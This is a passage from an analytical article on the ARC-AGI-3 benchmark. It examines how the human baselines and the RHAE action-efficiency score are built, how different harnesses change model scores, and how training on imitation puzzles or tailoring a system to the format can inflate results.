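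This selection is stronger in later levels, because only people who complete one level can try the next. In ka59, seven of the ten players completed the first level, but only three completed the last. The baselines for late levels, which count most towards the score, come from the most able or most persistent players.

The human baselines also come from very few people. When the benchmark launched, ARC Prize set the baseline for each level at the second-best result. In April 2026 it switched to the median because a single lucky choice could decide the baseline. It had found at least one level where players could not know the shortest route at the start and an early choice could rule it out.

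When only two or three people complete a level, however, the median as ARC Prize defines it is still the second-best result. In the released data, only two people completed the last level of bp35 and of sp80, and only three completed the last level of g50t, ka59 and su15. If ARC Prize calculated the baselines from these plays, the change to the median had no effect on the last level of those five environments, where protection against luck was most needed.

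The effect was moderate elsewhere. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) compared the baselines of 15 public environments that ARC Prize republished at the time of the change. The total rose about 11%, from 9,215 actions to 10,253. Part of this increase may come from changes to the environments, since ARC Prize released new versions of them on the same day.

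## Scoring by number of actions

ARC Prize uses the human baselines to calculate a score called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). The score depends on how many levels a system completes and how many actions it needs compared with people.

### Why wins are not enough

A score that counted only wins would reward programs that try everything, like the search programs that led the 2025 preview competition. In an interactive test, each action provides a little more experience, so the number of actions can stand in for the experience term in Chollet's formula. The measure is rough because it counts every action equally, regardless of how much the action reveals.

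ARC Prize could have measured other resources, such as data, time, computation and risk. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the choice to combine them all into one number "opinionated". It argues that a system that takes fewer actions also needs less data and faces fewer dangers. This is only true on average, since one reckless move can be riskier than ten careful ones. But recklessness does add actions in these games, because a player who loses has to restart the level and repeat moves. The restart also counts as an action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), which tested several versions of a coding agent on the benchmark.

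The count includes both the actions a player uses to explore and those that carry out a plan. But the paper reports that some human testers reset a level to improve their efficiency after they had found the solution. If every action counts, replaying a level can only make the total worse. The testers may have misunderstood the rule. If their count did restart after a reset, some human baselines leave out exploration and are stricter than they should be.

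### From one level to the whole benchmark

For each level a system completes, let $h$ be the human baseline and $a$ the number of actions the system took. The ratio $h/a$ is its efficiency. The level score is the square of this ratio, up to a maximum of 1.15:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

A system gets 100% for a level if it matches the baseline, 25% if it needs twice as many actions, and zero if it doesn't complete the level.

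The next step combines the levels of an environment. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, because early levels are easy and a player may get through them by luck. If the environment has $n$ levels and the system completes the first $k$, the environment score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

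The right-hand fraction is the weighted average of the level scores. The left-hand fraction is a cap equal to the weighted share of levels completed. If a system completes four levels out of five and gets 115% on each, the weighted average is 76.7%, but the cap reduces the score to 10/15, or 66.7%. *Witness* (2026), which uses RHAE for its own puzzle games, explains that very efficient play on one level can make up for wasteful play on another but cannot make up for an unsolved level.

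The benchmark score is the plain average of all the environment scores, so it lies between 0% and 100%.

ARC Prize modelled the formula on Success weighted by Path Length, a measure from robot navigation that Peter Anderson and colleagues proposed in 2018. For $N$ trips it is

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ell_i)}$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the robot reached its destination and 0 if it did not, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest route, and $p_i$ is the distance the robot travelled. A robot that takes 20 metres to reach a place 10 metres away gets 0.5 for the trip. RHAE would give it 0.25, because of the squaring.

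For its baseline, RHAE also replaces the shortest route with the number of actions that newcomers took. Only someone who already knows the rules can take the shortest route, so a system that had to discover them would almost never score 100% against it.

### A worked example

Suppose an environment has five levels and an agent completes the first three. It matches the human baseline on level 1 and needs twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3. The action counts here are invented:

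| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Efficiency | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | Not completed | – | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not completed | – | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 2.25 and the weights add up to 15, so the agent scores 15%. Without squaring, the sum would be 3.5 and the score 23.3%. The agent completed 60% of the levels, but those levels carry only 40% of the weight. It lost 85 percentage points: 60 on the two levels it did not complete and 25 for extra actions.

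ARC Prize compares actions on each level separately because levels differ greatly in length. In vc33, people need about 50 actions for level 6 and fewer than 5 for level 1. If the score used the total for the environment, taking 10% more actions on level 6 would add as many actions as people need for level 1.

The weights also reduce the penalty for exploring early. In a six-level environment, a player who takes twice as many actions as the human count loses 3.6 points on level 1 but 21.4 points on level 6. The best policy is therefore to experiment freely at the start and use fewer actions later, as long as what the player learns early is still useful in the later levels.

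### Where the paper and the documentation differ

The formula printed in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring:

$$S = \left(\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)\right)^2$$

This would allow a level score of up to 132%. The paper's text gives a maximum of 115%, and ARC Prize's documentation squares the ratio first and then caps the result at 1.15. *Workspace Optimization* and *VISTA* (2026), which describes a harness that gives models images of the games, also write the official formula this way. The printed version is therefore almost certainly a mistake. With a baseline of 100 actions, a player reaches the maximum at 93 actions under the documented rule, but at 86 under the printed one.

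The other difference is the number of levels. The paper sets $n$ at 5 and the documentation also uses a five-level example, although the design rules require at least six levels. In ARC Prize's human data, each public environment has 6 to 10 levels, and *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 environments, an average of 7.3. The five-level formula may be left over from an earlier design. According to *Workspace Optimization*, the environment cn04 had five levels until ARC Prize replaced it with a six-level version in April 2026.

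The general formula works for any number of levels, but the weights in the paper's example don't apply to the real environments. The first level is worth 6.7% of the score in a five-level environment, 4.8% in a six-level one and 1.8% in lf52, which has ten levels.

### The action budget

ARC Prize stops a model when it has used five times the human baseline on a level. It does this to save money, since testing a frontier model on the full set can cost tens of thousands of dollars. A model that completes a level with its last permitted action has an efficiency of 1/5 and gets

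$$\left(\frac{1}{5}\right)^2 = 0.04$$

or 4%. This is the lowest possible score for a completed level in an official run.

A model that reaches the cut-off on one level can't play the later ones, so the cut-off can greatly lower its score. The paper says that the difference is negligible because a slower win would have earned so little anyway, but that is true only of the level on which the model is stuck. Suppose a model needs six times the baseline number of actions to work out the first of five levels and then plays the other four as efficiently as people. It would score 93.5% without the cut-off and zero with it. Official runs can't show how often this happens, because they end at the cut-off. The human testers had a time limit but no limit on actions.

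### The revision of April 2026

ARC Prize changed the scoring on 14 April, three weeks after launch, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). To reduce the effect of luck, it changed the baseline for each level from the second-best person's number of actions to the median among people who completed the level. By the time of the change, people had submitted nearly a million scorecards on the public environments.

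ARC Prize also raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%, after seeing players beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still score below 100%. Under the old limit, higher scores on the other levels could not make up for the weak one. For example, a player who gets the maximum on the first four of five levels and uses 20% more actions than the baseline on the last would have scored 89.8% under the old limit and scores 99.8% under the new one. The same release of the ARC Prize toolkit added the cap for each environment, which was unnecessary when no level could score more than 100%.

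The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives a different reason for the limit. If people need 20 actions to complete a level and a system finds an exploit that takes 2, the unlimited score for that level would dominate the environment's total score. This explains why there is a limit, but ARC Prize set it above 100% because of the problem of the weak level.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* lists the original launch scores, and the revised paper gives new ones:

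| Model | Score at launch | Score in the revised paper |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| xAI's Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

GPT-5.4's score fell, and the paper does not explain why. The new rules can't lower the score of an unchanged run, because they either made the baseline easier or left it the same. Ordinary rounding doesn't explain the drop either, since 0.26% would round to 0.3%. ARC Prize may have changed some of the semi-private environments or run the models again. It put the overall effect of the revision at about half a percentage point for both people and AI, but none of these four models gained that much.

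The order of the models also changed, but this matters little because their scores are so close. If all 55 semi-private environments had six levels, completing the first level of one environment at human efficiency would add 0.087 percentage points to the benchmark score. Opus 4.6's score of 0.50% would then equal about six first levels, and its lead over Gemini about one.

### Partial ability

The effect of squaring is easiest to see by comparing four invented ways to play a six-level environment:

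| Play | Levels completed | Score without squaring | RHAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six levels with twice the human count | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| First three levels with the human count | 50% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| All six levels with five times the human count | 100% | 20% | 4% |
| First level only, with the human count | 16.7% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

A player who solves the whole environment slowly can thus score less than one who solves only the introductory level. momom2 objects that the formula penalizes below-human play quadratically "for no reason" and is most informative only near human performance. The second part is true because squaring spreads scores out when efficiency is above one half and squeezes them together when it is lower. A model that improves from five times the human action count to four times gains 2 points on a level, compared with 5 without squaring. Improving from 1.25 times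 the human count to matching it gains 36 points, compared with 20.

ARC Prize replies that an unsquared score would give half credit to a player who needs twice as many actions as people, and so would not separate near-human play clearly enough from much worse play. Squaring the score is reasonable for a test of whether AI has reached human level, but it is less suitable for tracking progress from far below, because it can make steady improvement look like a sudden leap. A model that halves its actions from four times the human count to twice, and then halves them again, goes from 6% to 25% to 100%.

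The scores of March 2026 were low because the models had completed very little, not because efficiency was squared. The cut-off means that efficiency on a completed level is never below 0.2, so removing the square can multiply a score by at most five. Opus 4.6 would have scored no more than about 2.5%. Even if ARC Prize had ignored efficiency and given full credit for each completed level, with the same weights, Opus 4.6 could not have scored more than about 12.5%.

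momom2 also complains that the score can't measure superhuman performance. The limit does hide a great deal once an agent becomes efficient. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a run on the public set in which an agent called SARBLOH got the maximum on 62% of the levels it completed. Its results on those levels could have been slightly or vastly better than the human baseline, and RHAE would have been the same. *VISTA* therefore reports the total number of actions as well, and *Witness* also gives scores without the limit.

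The baseline is also stricter on some levels than on others. momom2 points out that it is sometimes close to the shortest possible solution, while on other levels people wasted many moves. Equally good performances on different levels can therefore earn different scores.

### Thinking is free

RHAE doesn't count anything a model does between actions, so it discourages brute force only in the environment. Once a system understands the rules, it can write a simulation and search millions of action sequences in it without taking an action in the environment. SARBLOH works partly this way, writing search programs in Python and then submitting whole series of moves. On the levels it completed, its median action count was 0.77 times the human baseline.

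This fits Chollet's definition, which leaves out computation, because a simulation only works out the consequences of what the system has already learned and provides no new experience of the environment. But it means a high RHAE may require an enormous amount of computation.

### Models are not told the scoring rule

The official prompt includes "Your goal is to win" but doesn't mention that the number of actions affects the score, that the run will end after too many, or that exploring lowers the score less on the first level than on the last. A model may therefore reasonably try things out when it could have been more careful.

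ARC Prize answers that people received the same short prompt. Their pay also gave them no direct reason to save actions, since the bonus depended only on finishing an environment. This makes the comparison fairly even, but not entirely, because a person with 20 minutes per environment has some reason not to press keys aimlessly, while a model has no time limit. The score measures how efficient a system is by default, which could differ from how efficient it can be when asked to save actions.

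### A different scale

On ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the score is the share of puzzles solved, so a system that solves them all gets 100%. A system that solved every ARC-AGI-3 environment but took twice as many actions as humans would get 25%. The Decoder warned when ARC-AGI-3 launched that its scores are not comparable with those on the older tests. ARC Prize is open about the change, which follows from its view that intelligence is efficiency, but it still reports all three scores as percentages on similar charts.

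Even scores based on the same formula can mean different things. *Witness* sets its baseline at the average for team members who had not seen the rules, and its main result covers only the first five of twenty levels. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) uses a similar formula for a set of mazes, but its baseline is 70% of each maze's step limit rather than human performance. If an agent can't exceed the step limit, the minimum score for a solved maze is 49%, compared with 4% for a solved level of ARC-AGI-3.

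### Completion rate and cost

The simplest alternative to RHAE is the share of levels completed. It is easy to understand and closer to the scores on the older tests. SARBLOH completed 143 of the 183 public levels in the same run, or 78%, while its RHAE was 59.4%. *Workspace Optimization* reports that a harness from the company Symbolica AI, using Opus 4.6, completed 113 of 182 levels, or 62%, with an RHAE of 36.08%. (The total of 182 suggests that it played the versions from before the April revision.)

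In both cases the completion rate is much higher than RHAE, partly because extra actions lower RHAE and partly because the levels an agent misses are always the last ones in an environment, which carry the most weight. An agent that completes four levels out of six has a completion rate of 67% but an RHAE of at most 48%.

The completion rate rises with the number of moves a program may make, which is the weakness ARC Prize wanted to avoid. It is most useful alongside RHAE, because the two together show whether a system failed to solve levels or solved them with too many moves. For example, a system with an RHAE of 25% is capable but inefficient if it completed every level, whereas if it completed only half, it played well until it got stuck.

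The cost of a run reflects how much a model thinks, which RHAE does not measure. ARC Prize's official leaderboard plots each model's score against the cost of its run. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists developers' self-reported results, includes a system called Tycho that scored 100.0% on the public set for $2,986, or about $119 per environment. Symbolica's run cost about $1,005, or about $40 per environment.

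For comparison, the human testers' fee works out to about $14 per environment before bonuses. The fee covered their time, including failed attempts, so it is not the price of a solved environment. Dollar costs also change whenever a provider changes its prices, even if the model does the same work. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* instead reports a measure based on tokens. Price changes don't affect this measure, but a token from a large model can take far more computation than one from a small model.

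## How the test setup changes the score

A model always plays ARC-AGI-3 through a harness, which handles memory and tools and determines how each frame is shown to the model. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), it can present a frame as an image, a grid of symbols, a summary of objects or a list of changes. ARC Prize now uses two harnesses of its own for frontier models. In September 2026, the same model's best score was 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

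### Between two moves in the Standard harness

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness has to send it all the information it needs before each move. The Standard harness is ARC Prize's minimal setup, the same for every provider. It sends a short prompt, the recent frames as text, and the model's earlier replies. The model reasons privately, then writes a reply containing an action. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the model can name the action in ordinary text or in a fixed format, and the harness prompts the model again if a reply in the fixed format is invalid.

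After the move, the harness discards the private reasoning and adds only the visible reply to the history. At launch, the prompt told models that their entire reply would carry over to the next turn. *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) quotes a more explicit version from September: "Include any context you want to carry forward in your reply".

Suppose a model concludes in its reasoning that a red tile rotates the symbol a quarter turn, but its reply contains only the next action. On the next move, its input includes the old frames but not that conclusion, so it has to work out the rule again. If it had written "red tile = quarter turn" next to the action, the rule would still be in its input.

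When the history exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest turns, including any notes the model wrote in them, so the model has to copy anything important into later replies. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so the history can hold at most 42 frames. People need about 50 actions for level 6 of vc33, so even an efficient player would lose the first frames of that level before finishing it.

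The actual number of frames is usually lower, because characters separate the numbers and some actions produce several frames. Lencevicius ran four games with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in a harness that summarized the history when it reached 175,000 tokens. A token contains at least one character, so this limit is at least as large as the Standard one, but the history still reached it about every six moves.

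How much harm this does depends on whether the model can find a lost fact again. Lencevicius tested this in a simple artificial task in which GPT-6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, needed a fact from an earlier step. The model answered correctly in all 200 trials with the full history, and in all 200 when the harness had dropped the fact but the model could look it up again. When it could not look the fact up, it was right in only 15 of 200 (7.5%), about the same as guessing among the ten options. Inviting the model to take notes, as the Standard harness does, raised its success rate only to 28.5%, because the notes still contained the fact in just 21.5% of the trials.

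In ARC-AGI-3, a model can often recover a rule it has lost by repeating an experiment, but the extra actions lower its RHAE and bring it closer to the cut-off.

### OpenAI's experiment

OpenAI examined the harness in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the semi-private set. In the attempts it reviewed, the model thought for a long time before each action and made little progress. OpenAI then ran the 25 public environments with two settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the history, and compaction replaces a long history with a summary.

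On this set, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with the two settings. With the settings, it also produced about one sixth as many output tokens, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch before every move. OpenAI published only the combined effect, so it is unclear how much each setting contributed.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that had just given Anthropic's Opus 5 the record. The two scores come from different harnesses and different environments. GPT-5.6 Sol's score is from the public set, while Opus 5's, like other official scores, is from the semi-private set. When GPT-5.6 Sol was run on both sets in the same harness, it did worse on the semi-private one, so its 38.3% may overstate how well it would have done on the environments Opus 5 played.

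That pattern agrees with the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, which calls the public environments easier. However, ARC Prize's current testing policy says that the public set is harder and that scores should be higher on the semi-private set. The policy does not explain the reversal.

ARC Prize first replied to OpenAI that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps the comparison fair. According to The Decoder, the dispute was over whether ARC Prize had accessed OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, the two companies' models were tested under different conditions even though the harness was the same.

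Chollet then proposed a rule for which settings are fair. It allows general-purpose settings that a provider did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that every user of its API can turn on. It excludes harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. The Decoder took his reply as a concession that the official 7.8% had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

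### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

ARC Prize's second setup, the Provider Adapter harness, fits Chollet's rule. It uses each provider's own features to preserve reasoning between moves and compact long histories. ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies:

| Effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost | Difference in points |
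|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

The best scores, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Adapter harness, come from different effort levels. At maximum effort, the Adapter harness scores 35.9 points higher, and the gap is larger at every other level. The harness affects the score more than the effort level does. Even the worst Adapter run beat the best Standard run by 34 points.

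The Adapter scores all lie within 3.2 points of one another, so in this harness the benchmark can no longer distinguish between Astra's effort levels. High effort's lead over maximum effort means little because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI gave journalists 98.6% before the launch and then published 99.99%. The first figure matches the maximum-effort run and the second is close to the high-effort run, so OpenAI may have switched to its best result.

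In the Adapter harness, the cost of a run fell steadily as reasoning effort rose, and in the Standard harness the run at maximum effort was the cheapest. More thinking uses more tokens per move, but it probably reduces the number of moves, and each move requires sending the history again. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast as the Standard runs and used 49% fewer tokens. All twelve runs in the table cost more than the $10,000 per-run limit in ARC Prize's testing policy, and ARC Prize does not explain the exception.

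Surprisingly, Astra scored higher in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%). Chance is an unlikely explanation for this 17.7-point difference. Even if Astra scored either 0% or 100% on each of the 55 environments and luck decided which, the difference between two such runs would typically vary by about 8 points.

A likelier explanation is that a model with private reasoning switched off has to reason in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, the model does some of its reasoning in private, and that part is lost after the move. This would also explain why the Adapter harness, which keeps both kinds of reasoning, shows no such dip. ARC Prize has not explained the dip, but replays could be used to test this explanation. If it is right, Astra's replies should contain more of its reasoning at no effort than at low effort.

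Many news reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW later pointed out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

### Which part of the setup matters

The two harnesses differ in several ways at once. The Standard harness drops old turns and invites the model to take notes. The Adapter harness summarizes old turns and keeps private reasoning, but contains no such invitation. Lencevicius changed these features one at a time, running Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games:

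| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Private reasoning kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (Standard) | Yes | No | 9.2% |
| Summarized | Yes | No | 63.1% |
| Summarized | No | No | 36.3% |
| Summarized (Adapter) | No | Yes | 71.8% |

Replacing dropped turns with summaries closed most of the gap, although the model still lost its private reasoning after every move. Removing the invitation to take notes then lowered the score by 27 points, and keeping the reasoning raised it by more than that. Lencevicius did not test summaries, notes and retained reasoning together.

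The experiment is too small to show precisely how large each effect is. Each average comes from one counted run per game, and two runs of the game ft09 in the same Standard setup scored 58.2% and 18.1%. In the third setup, an earlier run of ft09 scored 71.4%, and the counted run scored 18.1%. Counting the earlier run instead would raise that setup's average to 49.7% and reduce the apparent benefit of retained reasoning. Lencevicius also chose games in which the two harnesses had already produced very different scores.

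In a larger set of runs published by ARC Prize, the gap also appears with a model that OpenAI didn't make. Gemini 3.8 Flash finished nine of the 25 public games in the Adapter harness and none in the Standard harness. Of the first and second levels it reached, it completed 47 of 50 with the Adapter harness and 39 of 47 with the Standard harness. From the fourth level on, it completed 63 of 75 with the Adapter harness and 15 of 26 with the Standard harness.

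This would make sense if memory matters more as the history grows. But Lencevicius warns that every run stops at the first level it fails, so the rates largely reflect how far the runs got.

The result with summaries also suggests a compromise in which ARC Prize adds summaries to the Standard harness. This would still treat every provider alike, because a harness can prompt any model to summarize its own history.

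### Handmade harnesses

ARC Prize's two harnesses give the model the game, a prompt and some form of memory. Other developers add tools and strategies, and their scores on the public games show how much these additions can change the result.

The first step is a coding harness, such as OpenAI's Codex, which lets a model keep notes and run its own programs. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a system that goes further by giving the model a Python workspace to use as a simulator, a memory that carries over what it has learned, and about 50 lines of instructions for the games.

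*Schema* has the most elaborate procedure. The model writes its theory of the game as a program that predicts the next frame. The harness checks this program against every recorded move and uses it to search for a plan. The harness then carries out the plan one action at a time, stopping at the first frame that does not match the prediction.

GPT-5.6 Sol has played the same 25 public games in all of these setups:

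| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two settings | 38.3% |
| Codex, as tested in *Schema* | 62.3% |
| *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* | 85.1% |
| *Schema* | 96.7% |

*Schema* also measured what each part of its system contributes, using Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that take people the most actions. The full system scored 72.9%. The score fell to 58.8% when the model wrote its theory in prose instead of a program, and to 52.4% when the harness no longer stopped plans whose predictions had failed. In one level of ls20, the version without this check treated single-use refuelling stations as reusable. It continued for 42 actions after the first wrong prediction and ran out of energy.

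*Schema* concludes that frontier models can understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use their knowledge. ARC Prize argues instead, in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, that scores obtained with a harness partly measure the human intelligence that went into building it. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a mock harness that replays recorded human games. According to the paper, it scores 100% on the public set. ARC Prize's community leaderboard lists a "Human Intelligence Harness", apparently the same one, at 95.3%.

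The paper's main evidence is the Duke University harness, which let Opus 4.6 search its past moves with its own code. The harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35. ARC Prize concluded that success on environments the researchers had seen does not carry over to unseen ones, and The Decoder described the tr87 variant as known and bp35 as unfamiliar. But the researchers had worked with only three other games, so the tr87 variant was also unfamiliar unless they knew it some other way.

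The same four researchers have a community leaderboard entry from 13 March 2026, before the benchmark's public release. Their system scored 50.2% on the whole public set. If they had still seen only three of the games, their method must have worked on many of the others.

*PRO-LONG* (2026), a later version of this approach, reports 42.4% for Opus 4.6 on a single attempt. It attributes the gains to full access to the record of play and reports that extra note-taking tools added little. Access to the record is a fairly general form of help, although developers could study the public games by then.

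Tools do not guarantee a good score. ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, an existing agent program, and gave it memory and the ability to run code. OpenClaw scored 5.2% on the public set at a cost of $2,912. The leaderboard doesn't list which model it used, so this result can't be compared directly with the others.

The highest claimed scores call for the most caution. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score with Opus 5. Strands is promoting its own software, and its post mentions no independent check. The post does not name the test set, but it refers to 25 games, the size of the public set.

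Strands nevertheless compares its result with 30.16%, Opus 5's official score on the semi-private set, so the difference of almost 70 points reflects different games as well as a different harness. Strands says developers use the same minimal harness in their products every day, but the code in its post contains ARC-AGI-3's action commands and uses tools from *PRO-LONG*. Chollet's rule would exclude this harness because it contains knowledge of the benchmark's format.

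### Equal conditions or normal use

ARC Prize originally planned to report official scores from only one setup, with the same prompt for every model, no tools and, as it put it, no harness. It reasoned that a future artificial general intelligence should not need help designed for a particular task. But this setup still included software that selected which parts of the history the model could see, and OpenAI's experiment showed that this selection could have a large effect on the score.

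In September 2026, ARC Prize decided to report results from both its Standard and Adapter harnesses. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Adapter harness measures how well a model does with the memory features its provider designed for it.

Using the same setup for every model makes it easier to attribute score differences to the models. It also keeps each model's notes readable, whereas ARC Prize cannot see the private reasoning that the Adapter harness preserves. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to pass under the Standard conditions.

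But equal conditions can suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning, which the Standard harness removes. The human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. ARC Prize's policy is to give people and AI the same testing procedure as far as possible, and the Adapter harness comes closer to this in one respect, because it lets models keep their earlier reasoning.

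The Adapter score is also more useful to a developer who plans to use the model with these features turned on. But it measures the provider's software along with the model. A company could raise its score by improving how it summarizes histories, without changing the model, and a better model from a company with poorer summaries could rank lower.

ARC Prize had expected providers to adopt the best general ideas from outside harnesses in their own products. Its example was step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique before OpenAI built it into its o1 model. Providers' services now include retained reasoning and compaction too, so accepting them is consistent with ARC Prize's original view.

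ARC Prize's policy is to keep code execution and other extra tools off by default and to list any exceptions in the published settings. When ARC Prize ran Astra in the *PRO-LONG* harness, which let the model write and run programs, it presented the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no such help.

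## Protecting the test from training and tailoring

ARC Prize chooses the harness for its official runs, but it does not control what developers train their models on. A score can rise without any gain in general ability if the model memorized test tasks that were in its training data, or was trained on huge numbers of generated tasks that resemble them. It can also rise if developers built the system around the known format, with tools and strategies that are useful for little besides these games.

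Contamination means that a model's training data contains test tasks or close imitations of them, so the model may have memorized the tasks or practiced on the imitations. Developers can also tailor a system to the test's format without training it, as they do when they build harnesses by hand around frontier models.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* paper divides the problem differently, into two kinds of overfitting. Overfitting is task-specific when someone builds or trains a system using the public environments and then tests it on those same environments. It is domain-specific when someone prepares a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. Secret environments prevent people from preparing for particular games, but people can still prepare for the format because it is public.

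### How a model can practise on imitations

The paper describes a simple way to prepare a model for a whole type of puzzle:

1. **Generate.** A model writes new puzzles in the style of the public ones.
2. **Solve.** It tries to solve them and writes out its reasoning.
3. **Verify.** Software checks which answers are right.
4. **Train.** The developers train the model on the reasoning that led to right answers, then start again with the improved model.

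For the earlier puzzle with the blue cell and the red wall, a generator could write a short program that moves a cell until it touches a wall, then run it on random grids to get the answers. The model would get only the grids, and the software would compare its answer with the program's, cell by cell. No person has to check anything, so this process can produce millions of puzzles.

Training on this volume of puzzles covers less of a benchmark when each puzzle combines more ideas. Suppose the puzzles draw on 200 basic ideas. These form 19,900 possible pairs, so a million random two-idea puzzles would include each pair about 50 times, and a model trained on them would hardly ever meet a new pair in the test. Three ideas per puzzle give about 1.3 million combinations, and a million puzzles would cover roughly half of them. Five ideas give 2.5 billion combinations, and a million puzzles would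 cover 0.04% of them.

Puzzles that combine more ideas are harder to prepare for. But a model that practises on many combinations may also get better at ones it has never seen, which would be a real gain in ability. The model gets no practice with ideas missing from the generator's list, however many puzzles the generator produces.

Searching the training data for copies of the test would not detect this kind of preparation, because the model has never seen the test puzzles themselves. In Chollet's terms, the practice has become part of the model's priors, so the same score is weaker evidence of intelligence.

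The loop should also work for interactive games. A model can write a small game, play it, and use the game's win condition to check its result. Developers could then train the model on the runs that won in the fewest actions. Games take more work to generate than grids because each one needs several levels that people or models can finish, but this doesn't rule out the method.

### Gemini 3 and the colour code

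ARC Prize believes that reasoning models have had this kind of practice on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Its published evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the puzzles as grids of digits, and each digit stands for a fixed colour in the pictures that people see. The prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colours, but the model wrote in its reasoning "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which matches the benchmark's colour code.

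Gemini 3 almost certainly learned the colour code from material about the benchmark. A model that matched ten colours to ten digits at random would get both of these right only 1 time in 90, and Gemini 3 had no obvious reason to use colours at all. The standard colour code for text terminals doesn't explain the match either, because it uses 3 for yellow and 6 for cyan.

This is good evidence that the model's training included the data, but it doesn't show that anyone trained it on generated puzzles. Hundreds of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles have been public since 2019, partly so that developers could train on them. The colour code also appears in papers and programs about the benchmark, so the training data of a model trained on a large part of the web would include it.

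The quotation also doesn't show how much of the score came from familiarity. A model could have learned all ten colours and still fail to find a puzzle's rule. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell whether the overfitting was accidental or intentional, or measure how much it helped. They also regard it as real progress that reasoning models can adapt to tasks some way from what they have learned.

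Testers could learn more by scrambling the digits differently in each puzzle or replacing them with letters. The rules would stay the same, but the colour code would be useless. If scores fell, familiarity with the format had been helping. Even if scores held steady, the model could still have benefited from practice on similar rules, which this experiment would not detect.

A system can get a modest score on ARC-AGI-1 without contamination or general ability. CompressARC, a prizewinning project from 2025, is a tiny neural network with 76,000 parameters (adjustable numbers). It starts from random values for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone, for about 20 minutes on one graphics card. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles.

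### Three sets of environments

For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize matched the difficulty of the public and private test puzzles. But the more closely public tasks resemble private ones, the better they serve as a template for imitations. ARC-AGI-3 gives up this similarity:

| Set | Environments | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Showing people and developers what the games are like |
| Semi-private | 55 | Testing frontier models over an API |
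| Fully private | 55 | Scoring the offline competition |

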